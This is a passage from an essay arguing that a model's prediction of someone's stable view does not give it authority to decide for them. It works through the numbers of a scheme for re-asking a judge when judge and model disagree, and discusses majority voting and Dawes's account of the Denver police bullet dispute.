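A person's authority to decide doesn't generally depend on their consistency. Voters may switch parties at every election, and officials still count the vote they cast, not the one we would predict from their history. A later valid will normally replaces an earlier one that contradicts it, even if the person thought more carefully about the earlier one. In both cases we distinguish what a person has decided from what they usually think. A model can provide evidence of someone's usual view, but it can't decide for them unless they or a legitimate body has authorized it.

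In a person's own affairs, their latest competent decision should normally bind. People can make exceptions in advance, as Ulysses did when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. Someone could tell a system to hold them to their usual rule when they are tired. That rule then binds because the person gave it authority over their later decisions, not because it is more typical of them. But they need a way to cancel the instruction when rested, or the system would keep treating a sincere change of mind as weakness.

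When someone decides as an official, their first properly issued decision should usually stand until someone reviews it, because other people rely on it. A judge who would now choose patient B can't take back a kidney already given to patient A. Officials also owe people equal treatment, so if a moderator removes one user's comment but keeps an identical one, that user has a fair complaint, even though the moderator's authority makes the removal binding for now.

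A model is useful here even if it has no authority, because it can show when to ask again. Suppose the judge is right about their own stable view 91% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about 13% of cases. If the system asks the judge again on those cases and follows the second answer, the result matches the judge's stable view 98% of the time:

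0.95 × 0.91 + 0.131 × 0.91 ≈ 0.98.

That is better than following either the model or the judge's first answer, and the judge still decides every case. The method works even with the bad model that ignores single parents and is right only 80% of the time. The system would then ask the judge again in a quarter of cases and still be right 96% of the time. The argument against deferring therefore loses much of its appeal, because overruling the judge isn't the most accurate way to follow their stable view.

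Asking the judge again works only if the judge is available for a second answer and answers independently instead of giving in to the system. With only two options, repeating a question only when the judge and the model disagree reveals the model's prediction. The system could hide this by also repeating some questions on which the judge and the model agree.

### When several people have equal standing

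When moderators split 55/45 over an insult, even perfect knowledge of each one's stable view would not settle the disagreement. No moderator's view has priority, so the first premise doesn't determine whose view to serve.

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron defends majority voting as a way of respecting people who disagree. A system that predicts everyone's vote to save time can't replace the vote itself, even if its predictions are accurate, partly because voters can still hear arguments and change their minds before they vote. Platforms could hold votes on general rules, though not on every comment.

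People with equal standing may also be able to settle part of a question together. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullets the police should use. Both sides had been arguing about particular bullets. Two researchers instead asked policymakers what mattered in a bullet, and the policymakers named stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much weight each concern should have, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet chosen this way was more effective and less likely to injure than the standard one, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

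Equal weights were a compromise about values, and people accepted them easily because one bullet was better than the old one in every respect they cared about. The kidney pair has no such option, since any set of weights leaves one patient without the organ. People who would have chosen the other patient can't insist that their answer prevail, but they can demand a say in setting the weights, the same weights for every patient, and a chance to reopen the question later.
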